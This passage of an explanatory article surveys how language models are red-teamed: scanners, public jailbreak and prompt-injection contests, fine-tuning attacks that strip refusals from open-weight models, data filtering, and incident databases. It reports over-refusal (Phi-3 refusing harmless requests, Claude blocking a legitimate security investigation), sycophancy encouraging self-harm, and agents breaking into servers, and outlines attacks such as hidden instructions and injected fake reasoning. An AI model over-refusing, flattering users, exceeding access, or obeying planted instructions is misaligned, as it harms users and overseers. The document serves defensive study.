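They also acknowledge that the agent may misunderstand its instructions or choose poor attacks, and that they have not formally compared its choices with human experts' choices. The three hours covered only three types of attack, and a full assessment takes days. They contrast this with weeks of manual work, but did not time anyone doing the same job by hand. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda added that the agent sometimes refuses to build a test because its underlying model classifies the request as harmful. He said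 skilled people are still better at finding new kinds of attack.

### From a scan to a fix

Dheekonda also told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing the results and had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks. The scan found many faults, but there is no sign that it led to any fixes.

Microsoft made the best-documented repairs after a scan, before it released its Phi-3 family of small language models in 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle. One team trained the models to be safer, a separate red team attacked them, partly with PyRIT, and the first team used the results for further training. The red team checked PyRIT's scores by hand and corrected any errors. After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's prompts.

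This reduction partly reflects familiarity with the red team's tests, because the training targeted weaknesses that the same team had found. The team later tested a newer model, Phi-3.5-MoE, which resisted common jailbreaks but was vulnerable to role-playing over several turns in all four languages tried.

The safety training may also have made the models too cautious. On the public test set XSTest, Phi-3-mini refused 23% of the harmless requests, compared with 2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Phi-3-mini also refused fewer of the harmful requests, 75% compared with Llama's 82%.

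Still, PyRIT did what its developers hoped. It helped find faults, and the results went straight to people who could retrain the model, and they improved it before release. Microsoft controlled both the scanner and the model, which made this much easier than it would be for an outsider.

There is much less evidence about systems already in use. Microsoft said in 2021 that it ran Counterfit against its own live services, but its announcement described no fault found and repaired that way. The six attacks behind Mozilla's bounty probes had worked on live systems, but researchers found them through the bounty programme before Mozilla added them to the scanner. Companies that run Promptfoo whenever they change an application probably fix many faults without disclosing them. No developer of these tools seems to have published a case in which a scan found a fault in a product already in use, the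 owner repaired it, and a new scan with different attacks confirmed the repair.

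## Public contests to break language models

A public contest offers money to anyone who can invent a new attack, usually against models from several companies, whereas a scanner mostly repeats known attacks. The companies often fund the prizes and receive the winning attacks afterwards, so reports of faults go directly to people who can act on them.

### How a contest works

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest against AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), it worked as follows:

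1. *Targets.* The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. In each one, an agent with simulated tools has a job and a list of rules, and the attacker has to make it break them. A medical clerk, for example, must not reveal one patient's records to another. The agents ran on 22 models from eight companies, all under false names.
2. *Rules.* Contestants could attack through the chat or, in some scenarios, hide instructions in material the agent would read, such as a product description. New scenarios came out each week.
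3. *Judging.* Depending on the scenario, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, three language models voted on the conversation, or both. Contestants could appeal to a stronger model, and after that to a person at the institute.
4. *Prizes.* A pool of $171,800 rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model.

The appeals corrected only attacks that the judge had wrongly rejected, because contestants do not complain when it wrongly accepts one. The organisers found some wrongly accepted attacks when they read a sample. One scenario forbade the agent to speak French, and a contestant passed it by having the agent repeat a single word that looks almost the same in English. The published success counts are therefore probably a little too high.

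Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and some 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed in every scenario. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article for Gray Swan, gives success rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. (A session can contain several attempts, which is presumably why both rates are higher than 3.4%.)

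The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one try per scenario, the attacks broke each model in 20 to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were the most likely to work on others. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organisers, puts the share of attacks that transfer between models at 15 to 50%. One attack text, with only the request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

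More capable models were not consistently safer, and newer models did hardly better than older ones.

### Many targets or one

An earlier event, held in August 2023 at the DEF CON 31 hacker conference in Las Vegas, gave people much less time. More than 2,000 visitors each had about 50 minutes at a laptop to try to break chatbots from eight developers. They held about 17,000 conversations, or roughly eight each, while the average contestant in 2025 made about 900 attempts. The DEF CON event introduced many people to this kind of testing, but few of them probably had enough time to break a difficult target through repeated attempts.

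Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, by contrast, had a single target, a simulated assistant that reads a user's email (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Contestants had to write an email that made the assistant send a specific message to a specific address. They knew which defences they faced and could see which steps of their attack had worked, but not the assistant's replies. The prize pool was $10,000, with a bonus for levels that few teams solved (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge*, 2025).

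Because the target was always the same, the organisers could see where attacks failed. Of about 371,000 emails in the first phase, the assistant retrieved 362,000, and the defences failed to flag 180,000 of those. The assistant tried to send an email in 7,200 of these unflagged cases, and in 3,000 (0.8% of all the emails) it used the right address and message. Attacks that persuaded the assistant were also easier to catch. It tried to send an email in 19% of the cases that a defence flagged, compared with 4% of the others.

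The defences differed mainly in how many attempts it took to get past them. Teams that got past a text classifier had failed 89 times on average before their first success, compared with 506 times for those that got past a language model acting as judge. In one scenario, the contestant's email also had to make the assistant reveal a figure from another email. With all the defences combined, 17% of the teams that tried this on GPT-4o mini succeeded, compared with 60% against the text classifier alone.

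Abdelnabi and colleagues then strengthened the defences, partly using lessons from the attacks, and ran a second phase. This time nobody beat GPT-4o mini when it was protected by all the defences together. The researchers had changed at least six things at once, so the results don't show which change mattered most, but few contests have repaired the target and invited people to attack it again.

Anthropic's contest also had a single target, a chatbot protected by *constitutional classifiers*, which are filters that screen both users' messages and the model's replies. In the first round, which was by invitation, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. This here meant getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered a reward of up to $15,000, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

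Anthropic then opened a version to the public in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an unofficial summary of the same work, reports that 339 people sent it over 300,000 messages. The system withstood attacks for five days. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version that was attacked for 1,700 hours. No attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This is encouraging, but the first version had withstood almost twice as many hours of attack before the public broke it.

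### Who finds the faults

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second Gray Swan contest, held in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. Contestants could attack an agent only by hiding instructions in material it read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint that anything was wrong. The organisers switched off the filters that some companies put around their models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

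| Contest | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | 597 | about 3,000 |
| Anthropic's public test | 339 | over 300,000 | about 900 | 4 people passed every level |
| Agent contest, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | about 900 | about 62,000 |
| Hidden-instruction contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 |

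The averages hide large differences between contestants. In the late 2025 contest, the top 50 people, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts and also roughly 88% of the successes. If these were mostly the same people, their attempts succeeded no more often than anyone else's, so persistence may have mattered as much as skill. (They may also have spent more of their time on the difficult models.)

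The most useful attacks came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for texts that worked in several scenarios with only minor changes and found five groups. One contestant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote one of the next three groups.

The joint leaders of the spring contest had 924 "unique breaks" each, according to Croft. That is 44 times 21, so they may have broken every scenario on every model that counted. One of them, Kameron Bettridge, is a security engineer at a games company. Forbes reported in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* that he entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000.

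The other 2,000 participants were useful even if one person could break everything, because nobody knew in advance who that person would be. The best attacker on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom an ordinary search for security experts would probably have missed. Anthropic's invited testers found no universal jailbreak, but one of the 339 people in the public test did. In the study of twelve defences, the human attackers as a group did better than the best individual.

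This fits Raymond's rule fairly well, since the rule requires only one person to find a given bug shallow. A large crowd is more likely to include such a person, though they also need the time and a reason to stay. The part about fixing fits much less well, because a contestant who breaks a closed model can only hand over the attack, while a Linux user who understands a bug can send in a repair.

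For every model in the late 2025 contest, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the end. Many of them reused the same trick in a new scenario, so the count does not show how many separate faults there were. Still, nothing suggests that the rate of success would have fallen much in another week.

### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan has repeated the hidden-instruction contest several times in 2026, and on 20 October it relaunched its platform with its largest prize pool so far. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the new contest offered $300,000, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The company's first contest, in September 2024, offered $40,000, according to Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*.

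The targets have also become more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, describes them as production agents, which include the software that surrounds the model in a real product. Kahn adds that the public can only attack models with their safeguards on. In private contests, where Gray Swan vets participants and has them sign nondisclosure agreements, the targets are sometimes unprotected models. Gray Swan does not seem to have published results from the October contest yet.

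Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024, a clever contestant could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. An attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge. About 15,000 people belong to the platform's online community, and Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them. The new platform therefore has exercises for beginners, certificates, and a route into paid testing. (Gray Swan had already hired or contracted more than fourteen earlier winners, according to Croft.)

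Software may take over much of the search for attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks by having it compete against models that learn to resist them. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the late 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The 13% presumably describes single human attacks, because the crowd as a whole must have done better. Dziemian and colleagues' selection of successful attacks contains 109 against GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have broken it in at least 13 scenarios, about a third of the total. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 with only one attempt did about as well as the humans. GPT-Red, which needs no prize money, still did much better than a third.

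### Who gets the attacks

After the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received all the attack data. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests.

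The public release contains the test software and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full set of 2,679 selected attacks for them. For the spring contest, the organisers planned to keep the ranking private and update it with attacks from later contests. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the contest's attacks have not been released.

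There are two good reasons to withhold attacks. First, attacks transfer between models, so a published text that breaks one company's agent may break several others before anyone has retrained them. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in late 2025, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Second, developers can train on a public test until it measures little besides that training, as happened to some extent with ImageNet-C.

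Microsoft released 208,095 different attack emails from LLMail-Inject, along with a record of how far each email got and all the code except one commercial classifier. Contestants knew in advance that it would. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that defenders need the variety, because most public tests contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from a few templates. Their data supports this. In earlier tests, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist hidden instructions, but 32% of the released emails that had worked in the contest also succeeded against it.

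Criminals could also use the released data to generate new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks into 12 kinds and write 500 new ones without feedback from the target models. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The released emails aim to trigger one harmless action in a simulated inbox, which limits what a criminal could copy directly.

Gray Swan's compromise protects users of closed models, but it gives outside defenders the least useful attacks. Training a filter on 95 texts that failed against every closed model teaches defenders little about the attacks that worked. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the remaining attacks. Forbes reports that the company uses contest data to train two of its products, an automated attacker and a filter, and that this data is its main advantage over competitors.

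People who find a software flaw usually disclose it privately first, then publish it after a deadline that gives the owner time to fix it. This would suit contests too, but a slightly altered attack may still work on a retrained model, so a safe waiting time is harder to judge than for a bug like Heartbleed. Neither of the Gray Swan papers sets such a deadline.

### Whether later models are harder to break

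Some models are much harder to break than others. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favors Gemini 3 Pro, because contestants had developed 344 of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates for the remaining attacks would be about 37% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18% on Gemini 3 Pro.

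One kind of attack inserts fake reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own thoughts. It was among the common successful methods in the spring 2025 contest, and the paper on that contest described it in July. In the late 2025 contest, it had the highest success rate of the 27 kinds of attack that Dziemian and colleagues distinguished. OpenAI's own version worked over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which was released after the July paper. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

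That repair is real, but OpenAI attributes it to GPT-Red, not to the contests. Wallace and colleagues think that collections of human attacks are too small to train on, because models soon learn to resist those attacks but stay vulnerable to others. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training each of its main models since GPT-5.2, and it does not share the attacker. For OpenAI, the contest seems to have been most useful as an independent test. Other companies may well train on the attacks they receive, but there seems to be no public account of a specific contest attack that led to a specific repair.

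Gray Swan's latest ranking, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, gives the chance that hidden instructions compromise a model across 15 attacks. The chance is 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with the Claude models close behind. A year earlier, a Gemini model was the weakest in the contest. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are its customers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

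Not all models have made this progress. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones in the same ranking. The figure for one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was 94.3%.

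## Safeguards in models whose weights anyone can download

Contestants could break a model only through its inputs, but someone who has downloaded a model can also change the model itself, for example by training it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The same access lets other people study and repair the model, so open weights make some faults easier to fix and others nearly impossible.

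### What a download gives and takes away

Researchers with the weights have the white-box access that several of the attacks and repairs in earlier sections required. They can also repeat a test exactly, because a downloaded file stays the same, while a company may change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Outsiders can retrain an open model too, as developers have done with KataGo and the tissue-slide models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

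Defenders sometimes need a model that a company doesn't control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate. Closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

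The main drawback of releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which removed the fault for everyone who used its service. It can't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but the old copies would still work and people could keep sharing them. As Casper and colleagues point out, the developer also can't see what people do with those copies, and users can switch off any filter that comes with the model.

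Heartbleed was also slow to disappear, but the operators of vulnerable servers had good reason to install the patch. Someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses more often. New versions of an open model can therefore reduce ordinary errors and protect users from instructions hidden in their email, because those users want the fixes, but new versions do little to prevent deliberate misuse by the person running the model.

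People who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for such versions. Many are probably variants of the same few models.

### 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

*Tampering* means changing a model's weights, or changing its internal values while it runs. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against it, but they tested them with different attacks and measures, so nobody could compare the results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a free program to test them all in the same way. The University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI led the work, and the team included Kellin Pelrine and Tom Tseng, who had both worked on the attacks against KataGo.

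The researchers tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks. Two of the nine kinds of tampering train the model further on harmless text, as a company might when adapting it to its own business. Six train it on harmful material in various forms, and one alters the numbers the model computes internally while it answers.

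StrongREJECT, one of the judges that scanners use, scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means that the model complied with a specific and convincing answer. Hossain and colleagues also gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because a damaged model can comply with every request and still be useless to a criminal. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B answered only 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, down from 59%.

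For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Training on harmless text also weakened the safeguards, though less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after such training, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88.

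The exact scores depend on the judge. StrongREJECT can rate many harmless replies as harmful, and picking the highest score among 40 settings tends to select those mistakes. A small model can also give a convincing answer that is wrong. TamperBench is therefore strong evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but much weaker evidence that the resulting models could help anyone do serious harm.

The five models with added defences did little better than the others. One defence, TAR, trains a model while simulating attacks on it. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%, even before any tampering. Hossain and colleagues then applied each of seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

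They also tested whether different settings would improve the defences. They tuned two defences against a weaker attack that used little training and mostly harmless data, then tested them against both that attack and the strong one. The table gives harmfulness scores for the three clearest improvements.

| Model and defence | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, tuned defence | Strong attack, tuned defence |
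|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

A developer who tested Booster on Qwen3-8B with only the weak attack would have reported an excellent defence. Developers often seem to overestimate defences in this way. Papers on such defences commonly report that a model withstood thousands of harmful training examples or more, according to Casper and colleagues, but when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps.

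### The gap between refusing and not knowing

Removing a model's refusals can expose only the capabilities it already has. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free program from FAR.AI meant to measure the *safety gap*, which the paper defines as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with correct answers, and publishing those would itself be dangerous. The toolkit therefore multiplies two numbers:

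estimated dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of related test questions answered correctly.

The requests concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and the toolkit contains no answers to them. The test questions are harmless questions on related subjects from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. With their safeguards, most of the models answered fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons, but without them the models answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly affected the models' knowledge. Larger models knew more, with the smallest answering about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest 85%.

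If both models went from 5% to 95%, the estimate would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. A company that tested only the safeguarded versions would find them about equally harmless, even though the larger one would be much more harmful without its safeguards.

The product is a rough measure. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that answered at random and never refused would score 0.25. Answering harmless questions correctly also doesn't mean that a model could guide someone through a dangerous project, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high for this reason. They found the same growth with model size in the Qwen-2.5 family, but tested no others.

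### Leaving it out of the training data

If tampering can remove refusals but can't easily add knowledge, a developer could try to train a model that never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch. They chose biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could publish the work.

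Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would cost too much, so they designed a filter with two stages:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training data for these terms and accepted every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining ones and decided which were harmless enough to keep.

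Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. If developers skip the optional second stage, they lose more harmless text but are less likely to miss something dangerous.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a selection with more instructions and specialist material. One model trained on all of this text. For another, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. For a third, they filtered the first phase in the same way, but in the second phase they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed only 5%. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained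 on the same amount.

O'Brien and colleagues had difficulty measuring what the models didn't know. They used the biology part of WMDP, but always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they never showed the model the four options together and measured the probability it gave each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version, and did no worse than the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

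The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subjects, using up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after initial training.

One of those safeguards was Circuit Breakers, which adaptive attacks later defeated in every case tested. It trains a finished model to scramble its internal values when it processes harmful text. The knowledge apparently remains in the weights, because further training, even on Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the protection. Training on the same articles did not change what the filtered models knew about the removed subjects.

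### What ignorance does not prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Someone who already has the right text may not gain much from a model that repeats it, but a model that can search thousands of papers and combine them might be more useful.

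The resistance is also modest in absolute terms, since the longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips. Anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on their data and questions, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. Nobody has measured how much the need for such text hinders attackers.

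Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge that only a small part of the training data contains. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack, perhaps because a model must be trained on abuse to recognise it. Casper and colleagues also mention that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking without removing knowledge that defenders need.

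The filter also discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports on what appears to be the same filter, which found 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it removed were targets. If it is the same filter, it removed almost 5% of all the training documents by mistake. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents.

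In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go beyond filtering and train a model to get worse at the unwanted subject while it learns everything else. When that subject was medicine, a model with a billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. But the paper appeared only in November 2026, and much larger models may behave differently.

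O'Brien and colleagues designed both the filter and the attacks on it. Many defences that later failed had also done well when their own designers tested them. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably recover more of what the filter removed. Hossain and colleagues could have tested filtered models with TamperBench but concentrated on refusals. Since the Deep Ignorance models are public, any other group with a few chips can test them with new attacks.

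### 44% against 16%

Open-weight models also tend to refuse less even when nobody has tampered with them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company Scale tried 1,849 prompts on six models in September 2026. Each prompt was a single message written by a person, and together they covered eight kinds of cyberattack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and recorded a violation if a reply was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

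The leading open-weight model produced violations for 44% of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model produced them for under 16% (fewer than 300), and the two best for under 1% (fewer than 19).

Openness may not explain the difference. The closed models also differed widely from one another, which must have other causes. The developer of the open model may have done less safety training, or may have wanted a model that readily helps security staff. A company can also put filters around a closed model, so its low rate may come from the filters and not from the model. Separating these causes would require testing the same weights with and without the filters, and comparing open and closed models from developers who had put similar effort into safety.

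The percentages also don't measure danger. A weak model that agrees to write an attack program may write one that doesn't work, while a stronger model could do more harm with a single violation. A low rate may also reflect refusals of legitimate requests, a problem Hugging Face's staff ran into. Oathout and colleagues count such refusals as failures, but these percentages leave them out.

Finally, the test used one message per attempt on unaltered models. An attacker who has the weights can alter them, so even an open model with a rate of 1% could become far more compliant. An attacker on a closed service can keep trying over many messages, at the risk of losing the account. Scale's comparison is therefore a better guide to what a casual user would get than to what a determined attacker could do.

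### Whether to release the weights

Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory that led the TamperBench study, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability". The TamperBench team did not conclude that developers should stop releasing them. Rambhatla adds that closed models may have the same weaknesses. That is plausible, but outsiders can check for weaknesses far more easily in models they can download.

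Many companies agree with her about openness. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, more than 70 companies signed a letter asking American policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to open-source software, which most of the internet now relies on. Much like LAION in 2023, the signatories also expect openness to help people find and repair vulnerabilities. TamperBench supports the claim that openness helps people find them, but developers can repair only future versions, not the copies that people already have.

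Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company wanted a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published, he asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His main worry is biology, where a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. In such a case, giving attackers and defenders the same model would help the attackers more.

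Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that run open ones.

Withholding a model may not achieve much if a similar one soon appears elsewhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so he wants the United States to develop safer alternatives.

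A few months can still help defenders if they get the stronger model first, but they would have to patch much faster than open-source maintainers have patched the bugs Anthropic reported.

Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models itself, takes a position between the two. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in stages, for example by starting with a monitored service, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports it. Before releasing its model Inkling, the company had four outside organisations test it and trained a version to bring out its worst capabilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models. Comparing one new model with existing ones is sensible, but if every developer makes only that comparison, the total risk can grow a little with each release without anyone deciding to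 accept it.

The case for withholding weights is strongest when a capability helps attackers much more than defenders and filtering the training data can't remove it. If results like those in *Deep Ignorance* hold for larger models, a developer might be able to publish a generally useful model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge. Filtering is a harder solution to apply to cyber skills, because people who repair software need them as much as people who attack it.

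Developers need to know what their models can do after tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned removing unsafe material from the training data or a similar measure, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI had published a test in which its model, gpt-oss, was deliberately retrained to cause harm. Some of the other developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

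## Public reports of failures in deployed systems

Tests before release can't reveal everything a system will do in use. Some faults are discovered only after they have harmed someone, and other developers can learn from them only if somebody records what happened. Several public records of such failures exist, but they depend on what journalists, outside researchers and companies choose to publish.

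### From news story to incident number

The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. The incidents include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Anyone can submit a case by filling in a form with the address and text of a public source, such as a news story, a court filing or a recall notice.

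*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors then decide whether the source reports an incident. They look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm that occurred or nearly did. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, a company's leak of data collected to train a model doesn't count unless the AI helped cause it.

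| What happened | How editors treat it |
|---|---|
| A lawyer files a motion with citations that a chatbot invented | Incident |
| Someone catches the invented citations in a private draft | Product error |
| A bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice | Near harm, which counts as an incident |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually neither, because its safeguard worked |
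| A paper shows that a type of model is vulnerable, but nobody has exploited it | "Issue", recorded separately |

Under these rules, KataGo's weakness and the attacks from prize contests count as issues at most. The incident list therefore covers harm that happened or nearly happened, but includes few of the weaknesses that researchers find before any harm occurs.

If the event is new, an editor gives it a number and writes a neutral paragraph of about 500 characters. Editors file later articles about the event under the same number. They do not investigate whether a story is true, so they write "allegedly" or "reportedly" until a company admits the event or a court or regulator confirms it. One editor told the AI Incident Database that it can take a long time to find out when the harm began and who developed the system.

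Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that editors added 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618, to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026. By November, the database's front page showed incident number 1697.

### What the counts leave out

The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Many more people were using AI systems in 2025, and the database has no usage figures from which to calculate failure rates, so this 55% rise doesn't show that the systems became less reliable.

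The size of a collection depends heavily on how people gather the cases. An OECD monitor draws on news articles and lists about 18,900 incidents and hazards, over ten times as many. It also shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, instead collects posts on the social network X about AI systems that deceive users or defy their instructions.

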